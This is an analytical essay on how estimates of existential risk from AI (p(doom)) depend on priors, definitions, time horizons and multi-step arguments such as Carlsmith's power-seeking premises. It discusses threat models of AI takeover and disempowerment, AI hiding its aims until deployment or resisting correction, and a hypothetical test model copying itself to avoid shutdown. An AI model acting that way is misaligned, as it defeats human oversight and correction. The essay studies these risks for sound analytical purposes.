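# Whose priors and whose estimates to use when stating the level of existential risk from AI

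## What a stated risk level says, and what a prior is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently leave humanity with little power over its future. Researchers, executives and forecasters often estimate the probability of this, informally called p(doom), and published figures run from well under 1% to over 90%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They disagree this much even though both have access to much the same AI systems and research. There is no standard method for calculating p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has offered 10–20%, calls anyone's estimate a wild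 guess.

The figures come mostly from a few groups. Survey teams have polled thousands of published AI researchers. Staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, work with new systems before the public can. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. Forecasting studies often compare them with domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record. Researchers have recently begun asking AI systems to estimate the probability of AI disasters as well.

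### Credence, prior and posterior

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A prior is their credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. The same credence can be both, relative to different evidence. For example, someone's credence about AI risk after trying GPT-4 in 2023 was a posterior with respect to GPT-4 and a prior with respect to the next model they tried.

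How far a piece of evidence ought to move someone depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs the step from prior to posterior, is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

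posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a model in a test copied itself to another machine to avoid shutdown. They think this result is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their odds of catastrophe therefore triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

Someone who started at 1%, heard the same news and agreed about the factor of three would move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, a little under 3%. Neither person has made a mistake, yet they were 9 percentage points apart before the test and are 22 apart after it. The more worried person's odds are still eleven times the other's. Evidence that two people read in the same way brings their probabilities together only when it is strong enough to push both close to 0 or to 1. Moving someone from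 1% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 891, or six to seven independent findings as strong as that test.

People with the same prior can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A third person who starts at 10% might take the same test as a sign that evaluators catch trouble early, assign a ratio of one half, and drop to about 5%. So we cannot tell from a gap between two posteriors alone whether it comes from different priors or different readings of the evidence.

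The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives an example with a likelihood ratio closer to what real forecasters have in mind. The paper reports on an eight-week exchange in 2023 between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. To illustrate a usefully informative question, it describes a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning event will happen. If it happens, the sceptic moves to 3.37%; if not, to 0.41%. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 for the event. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, is still 1%, as it has to be, because someone who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

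The same exchange illustrates what people base their priors on. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents. Neither is a finding about AI, but each suggests a very different credence before anyone looks at an AI system.

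Other people's opinions can also serve as evidence. In June 2024 Hinton put the risk at over 50% on his own impression, and at 10–20% after allowing for the views of others. Their less worried views lowered his odds by a factor of at least four. Most people who quote him give the lower figure without mentioning the higher one.

### What a figure has to specify

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for his work on superforecasters, found that many expert predictions were too vague to be judged right or wrong. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is little use for a forecast of human extinction, but the measure and the deadline are still needed to tell whether two people are answering the same question. An AI risk figure can be compared with another only if it comes with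 the event, the time horizon, the conditions and the date on which the person gave it.

Defining the event causes the most trouble. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for the chance that AI kills everyone. Extinction sounds like the clearest case, but forecasters need a threshold even for that. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. A separate category, "catastrophe", meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet even this lower threshold.

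Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition most later writers start from, counts any outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. This definition is hard to apply because people have to agree on what a good future would contain before they can agree that humanity has lost its potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers a definition in terms of extinction and later discusses whether a more purely descriptive one is possible. As a workable middle course, this report uses the term to mean human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

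The Forecasting Research Institute wanted a definition that a judge could in principle check. It covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", meaning either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, in each case for at least a million years and beginning before 2100. But it would exclude a future in which AI systems seized control, ran a booming economy and kept a few million people alive with no say in anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the wording covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover.

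Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's credence in extinction can't exceed their credence in existential catastrophe. Their credence in existential catastrophe can be higher or lower than their credence in the death of 10% of humanity, because either event can happen without the other. An AI-designed plague could kill 15% of people and leave a world that recovers, and a takeover that kills nobody could permanently end human control. Phrases such as "really bad" are vaguer, and might cover any of these events or a severe economic depression.

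Changing the time horizon can change a figure by an order of magnitude even when the forecaster's opinion stays the same. Harford reports that the AI systems Tetlock and colleagues use as forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Informal figures often have no horizon. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several horizons in common use, from five years to two centuries, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever".

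People who state a risk level tend to leave out its conditions, the "if" clauses. Some give the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability; others also account for the chance that nobody will. Estimates differ just as much depending on whether the speaker assumes that people will try to prevent the disaster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in 2023 that he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but that it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post about the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's dislike of the term, recommends always separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. One commenter replied that the conditional figure could badly overstate the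 danger, because builders will be using other techniques by the time superintelligence is built, and that people would quote the figure as a plain forecast. The commenter seems right about how people would quote it, but that is more a reason to state the condition prominently than to drop it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the audience's was around 50% before the event began. The adapted question added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which invites people to imagine that nobody steps in. But the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the poll can't show how much the added condition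 alone affected the answers.

The date matters because new evidence keeps arriving. People still attribute a range of roughly 5–50% to Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but it comes from an exchange published in May 2011, before any of the systems people now worry about existed. Here are some better-known figures, with the four items filled in as far as the sources allow.

| Whose figure | Figure | Event | Horizon | Conditions | Date |
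|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | none stated | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, in Axios | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 2025 |
| AI researchers (median), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 5% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none in this wording | none stated | 2023 |
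| Sceptics (median), Forecasting Research Institute | 0.12% | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | none stated | spring 2023 |
| AI forecasters, in Harford | under 5% | AI kills about 10% of humanity | by 2050 | none stated | 2026 |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team and Amodei is the company's chief executive. Hubinger's "over 10%" is for extinction within ten years, which is a small part of what Amodei's "25%" covers, everything that might go really badly. One person could consistently hold both views. The table therefore doesn't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger, though a reader who compares the two numbers will probably conclude that he is.

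### How far definitions alone can separate two people

One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange later put their own p(doom) at 20–30% and their credence in literal extinction at under 5%. The difference comes from futures where people survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what happens. If this person had answered one survey about doom and another about extinction, a reader might have mistaken the gap of at least fifteen points for a disagreement. The participant was trying to correct a common misreading of the study, and remembered its question as being about literal extinction. The question also covered unrecoverable collapse, so even people who took part can forget which event they were asked about.

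Christiano's 2023 figures show the same spread in one person's estimates. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives his 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in that time. He attributed nearly half of the 20% to causes other than takeover, such as more destructive wars, so that figure is not a subset of the 22%. A reader could take any of the three as his p(doom). Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

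The gap is even larger under wider definitions. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which AI systems take the reachable universe and leave humanity the Solar System could count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a decent outcome. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* argues on this basis that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. Critics answered that hardly anyone still uses the term that way, and that Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" might include the AIs. Usage seems unsettled. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of respondents did not regard disempowerment as doom, but only 21 people answered.

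Two people can expect the same outcome and still state very different risks of doom, because they define "doom" differently. A comment under King's post imagines two people who both think humanity will very probably lose power but probably won't die out. One counts the loss of power as doom and puts the risk at 90%. The other doesn't, puts it at 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. They disagree about whether the outcome is acceptable, though their percentages make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

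Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups about existential catastrophe by 2100, the median estimates were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group. When it asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%, but that question changed both the event and the time horizon. A further question kept the 2100 deadline and asked only about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were then 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group.

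## How priors and assumptions produce the figure

Definitions can't explain the gap that remained between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, so it has to come from their starting probabilities and how they read the evidence. People who explain their starting probability have usually looked at how often similar things have happened, divided the probability evenly among the outcomes they could think of, or broken the route to catastrophe into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. With each method, they have to make choices before they look at any finding about AI, and those choices change the answer a great deal.

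### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency a forecaster uses as a starting probability for a new case. A car insurer, for example, looks up accidents among similar drivers in the same city. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reckon that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which is good enough for insurance. Estimates of AI risk vary far more, because people disagree about which past cases AI resembles.

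One possible basis for a prior is the record of past technologies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) classifies AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Humanity survived all of those, so the observed frequency of existential catastrophe is zero, but a short run of harmless cases can't show that the next one will be harmless. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and k is the number that ended in disaster. With no disasters, it gives 20% for three cases, about 5% for 20 and about 0.1% for 1,000. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI is grouped with the few technologies that transformed the economy or with every invention. The count is also biased towards safety, because nobody would be alive to record a technology that had killed everyone.

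Past extinctions give a much lower figure. Mammal species tend to last about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. But none of those species had built its own competitor, so this rate may not apply to the risk from AI.

People who are more worried tend to choose cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one. How often the less capable species died out depends on which species they count. All the other kinds of human that shared the planet with early *Homo sapiens* have died out, although researchers disagree about how far our ancestors caused it. Chimpanzees survive in reduced numbers, and rats have thrived. Counting only other humans gives a probability of extinction near 100%, while counting all mammals gives a few per cent. The figure also depends on which outcome is being estimated. Chimpanzees are a better example of disempowerment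 than of extinction, because they survive but humans decide whether they have forests to live in.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. A human alone, without education or tools, would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so our power may owe as much to culture as to intelligence. His most important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build and train AI systems. People disagree about how much that control is worth, and we can't settle the question by counting past species.

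Tetlock defends the use of reference classes even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the record than a currency crisis is. They think we can't infer from the industrial revolution or past animal extinctions whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems a little too strong, because the record of past technologies gives some reason to doubt any particular story of ruin. But when the candidate classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about which class fits, and that judgement isn't based on the frequencies.

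### Spreading probability over scenarios

A person who finds no past case close enough might decide to favour nothing and give every possibility the same chance. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Growiec and Prettner provide a tree on which to try it, with four questions:

1. Will transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within the period?
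2. If so, will it take over the most important decisions?
3. If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing?
4. If its goals are good at first, will it resist correction when they later turn out to be flawed?

Doom follows from a yes to question 3 or question 4. With p1 to p4 as the chances of a yes at each question, the formula is:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

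Someone with no idea about any of the four probabilities might set each at 50%. The two terms are then 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this position "radically agnostic".

There are other ways to be agnostic on the same tree. Two of its five outcomes are doom, so a person who gives equal probability to outcomes rather than to answers gets 40%. A person who recognises only two outcomes, doom and no doom, gets 50%. If answers are still given equal probability, leaving out question 4 lowers the total to 12.5%, and assuming that transformative AI arrives raises it to 37.5%. All of these people could sincerely say that they have no opinion about what a powerful AI would do.

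Assigning equal probabilities to every outcome works for a die because its six faces are physically alike. "The AI takes over" and "the AI does not take over" have no comparable symmetry, so putting the probability of takeover at 50% is as much an assumption as putting it at 5%.

Growiec and Prettner also filled in the tree to match some well-known estimates, though they warn that the branch values are their own illustrations. Their results run from 0.01% to 95%. They got the lowest by giving transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving and putting 1% on each of the other three questions. They got the highest by giving it a 95% chance of arriving and treating takeover and misalignment as certain. The two results differ by a factor of about 9,500, and the different chances of arrival account for less than a factor of two.

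### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to build the figure from an explicit argument. It concerns "APS" systems, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and have enough strategic awareness to understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith stated six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his numbers beside two recalculations. One raises the probabilities of the first five premises to values a more pessimistic reader might choose, and the other changes only the first, to 100%.

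| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | More pessimistic | First premise certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 60% | 40% |
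| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **19.7%** | **7.9%** |

Carlsmith rounded his product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Much of his optimism concerned premises 3 to 5. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and thought that an AI successfully hiding its aims until deployment was a fairly specific prediction. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human power.

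He did not regard the 5% as stable. It moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. Certainty about premise 1 would have raised the product only to 8%, so he had very probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

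In the more pessimistic column, no premise's probability rises by more than 20 percentage points, yet the product nearly quadruples because the increases multiply (1.23 × 1.13 × 1.5 × 1.23 × 1.5 is about 3.8). Two people could find their differences on each premise unremarkable and still end up at 5% and 20%.

The last column shows how far evidence about capabilities alone can raise the estimate. If AI progress settles premise 1 and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his risk rises from 5% to 8%. If the same evidence also settled premise 2, by showing that companies badly want such systems, the product would still be just under 10%. His figure was low mostly because he thought people would manage to build safe systems, or would notice and correct the failures, and a model's scores on hard tasks are not direct evidence about either.

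Results about what models can do can be indirect evidence for premises 3 to 5. If APS systems arrive early, researchers have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and more years remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Someone who accepts this would assign higher probabilities to premises 3 to 5 as well. But this relies on a further belief about how speed affects safety, which a sceptic can reject without disputing any of the results.

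Evidence about AI capabilities can also separate the estimates of people who used to agree. Growiec and Prettner's radically agnostic person starts with a risk of 19%. Another of their scenarios assumes that transformative AI is certain, with probabilities of 30% for takeover, 30% for misalignment and 50% for resistance to correction, which gives a total risk of about 20%. If transformative AI arrives, the agnostic person's estimate doubles to 37.5%, while the estimate in the other scenario stays at about 20%.

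### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of this method say that multiplying the probabilities of each step tends to give an answer that is too low. Their standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets had Trump at 75%. The initial 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have even odds at the fifth.

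Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can go wrong in several ways at once. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to change your mind as much over an imagined surprise as you would over a real one. Some ways of reaching the outcome may skip a step. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can drive the product towards zero, and a sceptic has a motive to list more. Yudkowsky, who named this the multiple-stage fallacy, says he has never used this style of reasoning and calls it a doomed methodology.

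Carlsmith accepted part of the objection. He described his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. The figure also depends on which risks it counts. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition lowers the estimate simply by moving some risks into another category. Carlsmith's figure leaves out cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

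To check whether the number of steps affected the result, he also compressed the argument into three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He recognised that this was weak reassurance, because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The main defence of the method is that the multiplication is correct. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so any error must be in the numbers or the list of steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, who had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman agreed about the pitfalls but said he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He added that two bad examples don't show that a method is bad in general, and that businesses routinely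 multiply steps to predict what share of people will become customers, with better results than guessing the total. Nobody can measure Carlsmith's steps the way a business can measure its own, which weakens the comparison. Still, the alternative is to guess the total directly, and as Carlsmith pointed out, this can hide the fact that several things have to happen.

The choice of list can also bias the answer upwards. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point about lists of alternative routes. If someone names ten independent ways that AI could destroy us and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer thought Carlsmith's report framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, and that this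 framing probably lowered estimates. The effect could be large. A person who gives 50% to each of six steps towards catastrophe puts the risk at under 2%. If the same person instead lists six steps towards safety, all of them necessary, and gives each 50%, the risk comes out above 98%.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity could survive: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that leave us alive, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has an even chance of saving us once the others have failed, the risk is 6%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. According to the paper, this puts the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. A sceptic could answer that the list may omit some ways to survive, which would make the estimate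 too high. Similarly, a list of steps to catastrophe can omit some routes and make the estimate too low. Working from both lists is an easy way to test an estimate. If someone gets 5% from one and 60% from the other, their opinion isn't yet precise enough to quote.

### The case against quoting a figure

If the result depends this much on how someone sets up the calculation, perhaps nobody should quote it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research, but they argue that governments, at least, should not rely on such numbers. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

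One way to estimate existential risk from AI is to count past cases, but some researchers think AI has no suitable reference class. Another is to deduce the probability from a tested theory. Astronomers can do something like this for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory describes how technology and governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

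A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000 without losing a reputation for accuracy. They add that forecasters who are unsure have a reason to lean high, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens.

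This argument is strong against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1% rather than 0.001%, but much weaker against higher figures. In its calculation, the number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give, so several hundred would be enough to expose someone who never went below 20%. At any level of risk, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

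Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates mostly reflect the priors people bring to the field. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Since little evidence bears directly on extinction, they expect these priors to persist. They recommend choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

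Harford, writing in October 2026, questions the purpose of p(doom) figures. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations, as well as to make decisions, and he thinks exchanging these figures has become a ritual. He worries that it also distracts from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. His most useful example is a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Those machines turned out to include laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast of total demand would not have warned the company that its product was going out of fashion.

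The example counts against a bare p(doom), but not against an estimate like Carlsmith's, whose steps show where the danger is supposed to come from. A government focused on premise 3 would fund alignment research, while one focused on premise 5 would prepare to contain an AI system that had already caused serious damage.

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), although he thinks doom is very likely. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five reasons. He argues that the useful quantity is the chance of doom given a particular course of action, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He thinks intuitions about such things are rough, and that forcing them into a number can damage them. He adds that most people have never trained in assigning probabilities, and that in practice the number works as a mark of identity, like a star sign. He would rather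 ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, declines to give a figure because he isn't confident in his own, and because asking for one on the spot implies that such numbers matter more than they do.

Three scenarios in Growiec and Prettner's work support the second reason, since they start from very different beliefs about takeover and alignment but all give a figure of 15–20%. But the policy question has problems too. Commenters on the post asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, and how much risk a policy could leave and still count as preventing extinction. One said it would be "crazy" to discuss AI takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate.

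### What remains when someone refuses to give a number

Someone who declines to state a probability still has to act, and whether the action is justified depends on how large the risk is. Suppose that delaying a new model for a year would cost $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government would pay $10 trillion to avoid. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 2%. A minister who accepts those figures and approves the model anyway has treated the risk as lower than 2%. If the minister approves the model but calls the risk unknowable, others cannot examine what the decision assumed or what would have changed it.

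Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal launch even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. According to the paper, rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and there is no alternative to them when we have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

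Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on judgements of this kind. Saying that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk means comparing two probabilities, neither of which has a reference class or a tested theory behind it. A reader of their essay similarly objected that if the forecasts are so unreliable, policies should also be helpful on balance in case the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it concerns how much risk should justify a restriction, so someone could accept it and still believe the risk is 10%.

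When a prior is left unstated, it is usually that humanity will survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that debates about AI normally start from this assumption and then ask how probable a catastrophe is. The assumption may well be sound, but a low prior needs reasons just as a high one does, and anyone who leaves theirs unstated avoids the questions that Carlsmith has to answer about his 40%.

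The critics are right that a single percentage given without its reasoning implies far more knowledge than anyone has, but giving a range is a better remedy than giving no figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends interval probabilities for uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, such as "between 25% and 50%" instead of "40%", along with a description of the supporting knowledge and its strength. Under this approach, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate would be stated as 1–40%, with a note that it rests on theoretical argument and almost no direct observation. The range would still depend on his priors, but readers could see how much it did.

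## Whether one person's prior has a better claim than another's

Readers who see how much Carlsmith's range depends on his priors may still wonder why they should prefer his priors to their own. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades, mostly without AI in mind, about whether anyone's prior deserves to be preferred to another person's. A sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a worried colleague might put it at 30%, even though both mean the same event by the same deadline and have read the same papers. Some philosophers would conclude that at least one of them is reasoning badly, while others think that both could be perfectly rational and that neither has to change their estimate.

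### How many credences the evidence allows

Uniqueness is the view that for any body of evidence and any claim, only one credence is rational. Permissivism is the view that the evidence sometimes allows several. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains that uniqueness in Bayesian terms means that there is exactly one rational prior and that even a slight departure from it is a fault. If so, the sceptic and his colleague can't both be rational, and they couldn't be even if their estimates were 1% and 1.1%. Orthodox Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Stricter Bayesians add further rules, but Kelly notes that even they seldom believe in a single correct prior.

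Roger White, who has made perhaps the strongest case for uniqueness, asks us to imagine evidence that permits either believing a claim or disbelieving it. You could study the evidence carefully, or take a randomly chosen pill that gives you one of the two beliefs. Either way, your belief would be rational, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying. But studying is a better way to reach the truth, which suggests that the evidence never permitted both beliefs.

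Miriam Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies to White that people reason with standards, which for a Bayesian are their priors and conditional probabilities. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. A pill that gives you a belief at random might give you one that your own standards count against, so you have good reason to refuse it. Schoenfield admits that you can't defend your standards without using them, but she adds that White's side has the same problem, because nobody can show that their standards are the uniquely rational ones without relying on those standards.

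Schoenfield's positive case starts from ordinary disputes. Palaeontologists who have read the same journals disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call any of them irrational. Saying that their evidence differs because they have led different lives would mean counting a palaeontologist's knowledge of grocery shops in Ohio as evidence about dinosaurs, and then we could hardly ever tell who was better informed about anything. Schoenfield also asks how many black ravens a person has to see before believing that all ravens are black. Uniqueness implies an exact number, perhaps 28, and it is hard to see how being rational would enable anyone to find it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to derive exact credences from general principles and failed. The principle of indifference does no better with AI, where it gave anything from 12.5% to 50% on Growiec and Prettner's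 tree.

These examples make permissivism convincing for small differences. Kelly imagines two people at 0.7 and slightly less than 0.7, each of whom would readily call the other reasonable. The gap between 1% and 30% is much larger, a factor of 42 in odds. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* argues that permissivism does not easily explain how much and how widely philosophers disagree, and the spread of p(doom) figures looks like a similar problem. Schoenfield allows that rationality puts substantive limits on a person's standards. A permissivist could therefore accept both 1% and 30% while rejecting 99.99%, but would need to say where the limits are, and nobody has done that for AI.

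In *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, Simpson argues that Schoenfield's answer to the charge of arbitrariness fails, though he thinks a different appeal to standards can succeed. In a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggested that on some views the two sides have come close to disagreeing only about words.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

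A small example shows how much common knowledge matters. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that a fair four-sided die has landed on 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The die shows a 1. Alice knows that the number is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

Bob can work out that Alice's credence is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whatever she had learned. Alice can work out that Bob's is 1/3, because she can tell that the number isn't a 4. They can still disagree, because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his credence. As far as he can tell, the die might show a 3, and then she would think he might have seen a 4.

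Bob now says he is at 1/3, and Alice says she is still at 1/2. If the die had shown a 3, Alice would have used Bob's statement to rule out a 4 and dropped to 0. Bob can therefore infer that the number is 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2, and they agree without either having described what they saw.

For the general proof, let M be the smallest set of possibilities that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth, which is {1, 2} by the end of their conversation. If it is common knowledge that Alice's credence is a, she must have credence a whatever she might have learned within M. The probability of the event given M is an average of those credences, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, if Bob's credence is b, the probability given M is b. Because they have the same prior, the event has only one probability given M, so a = b.

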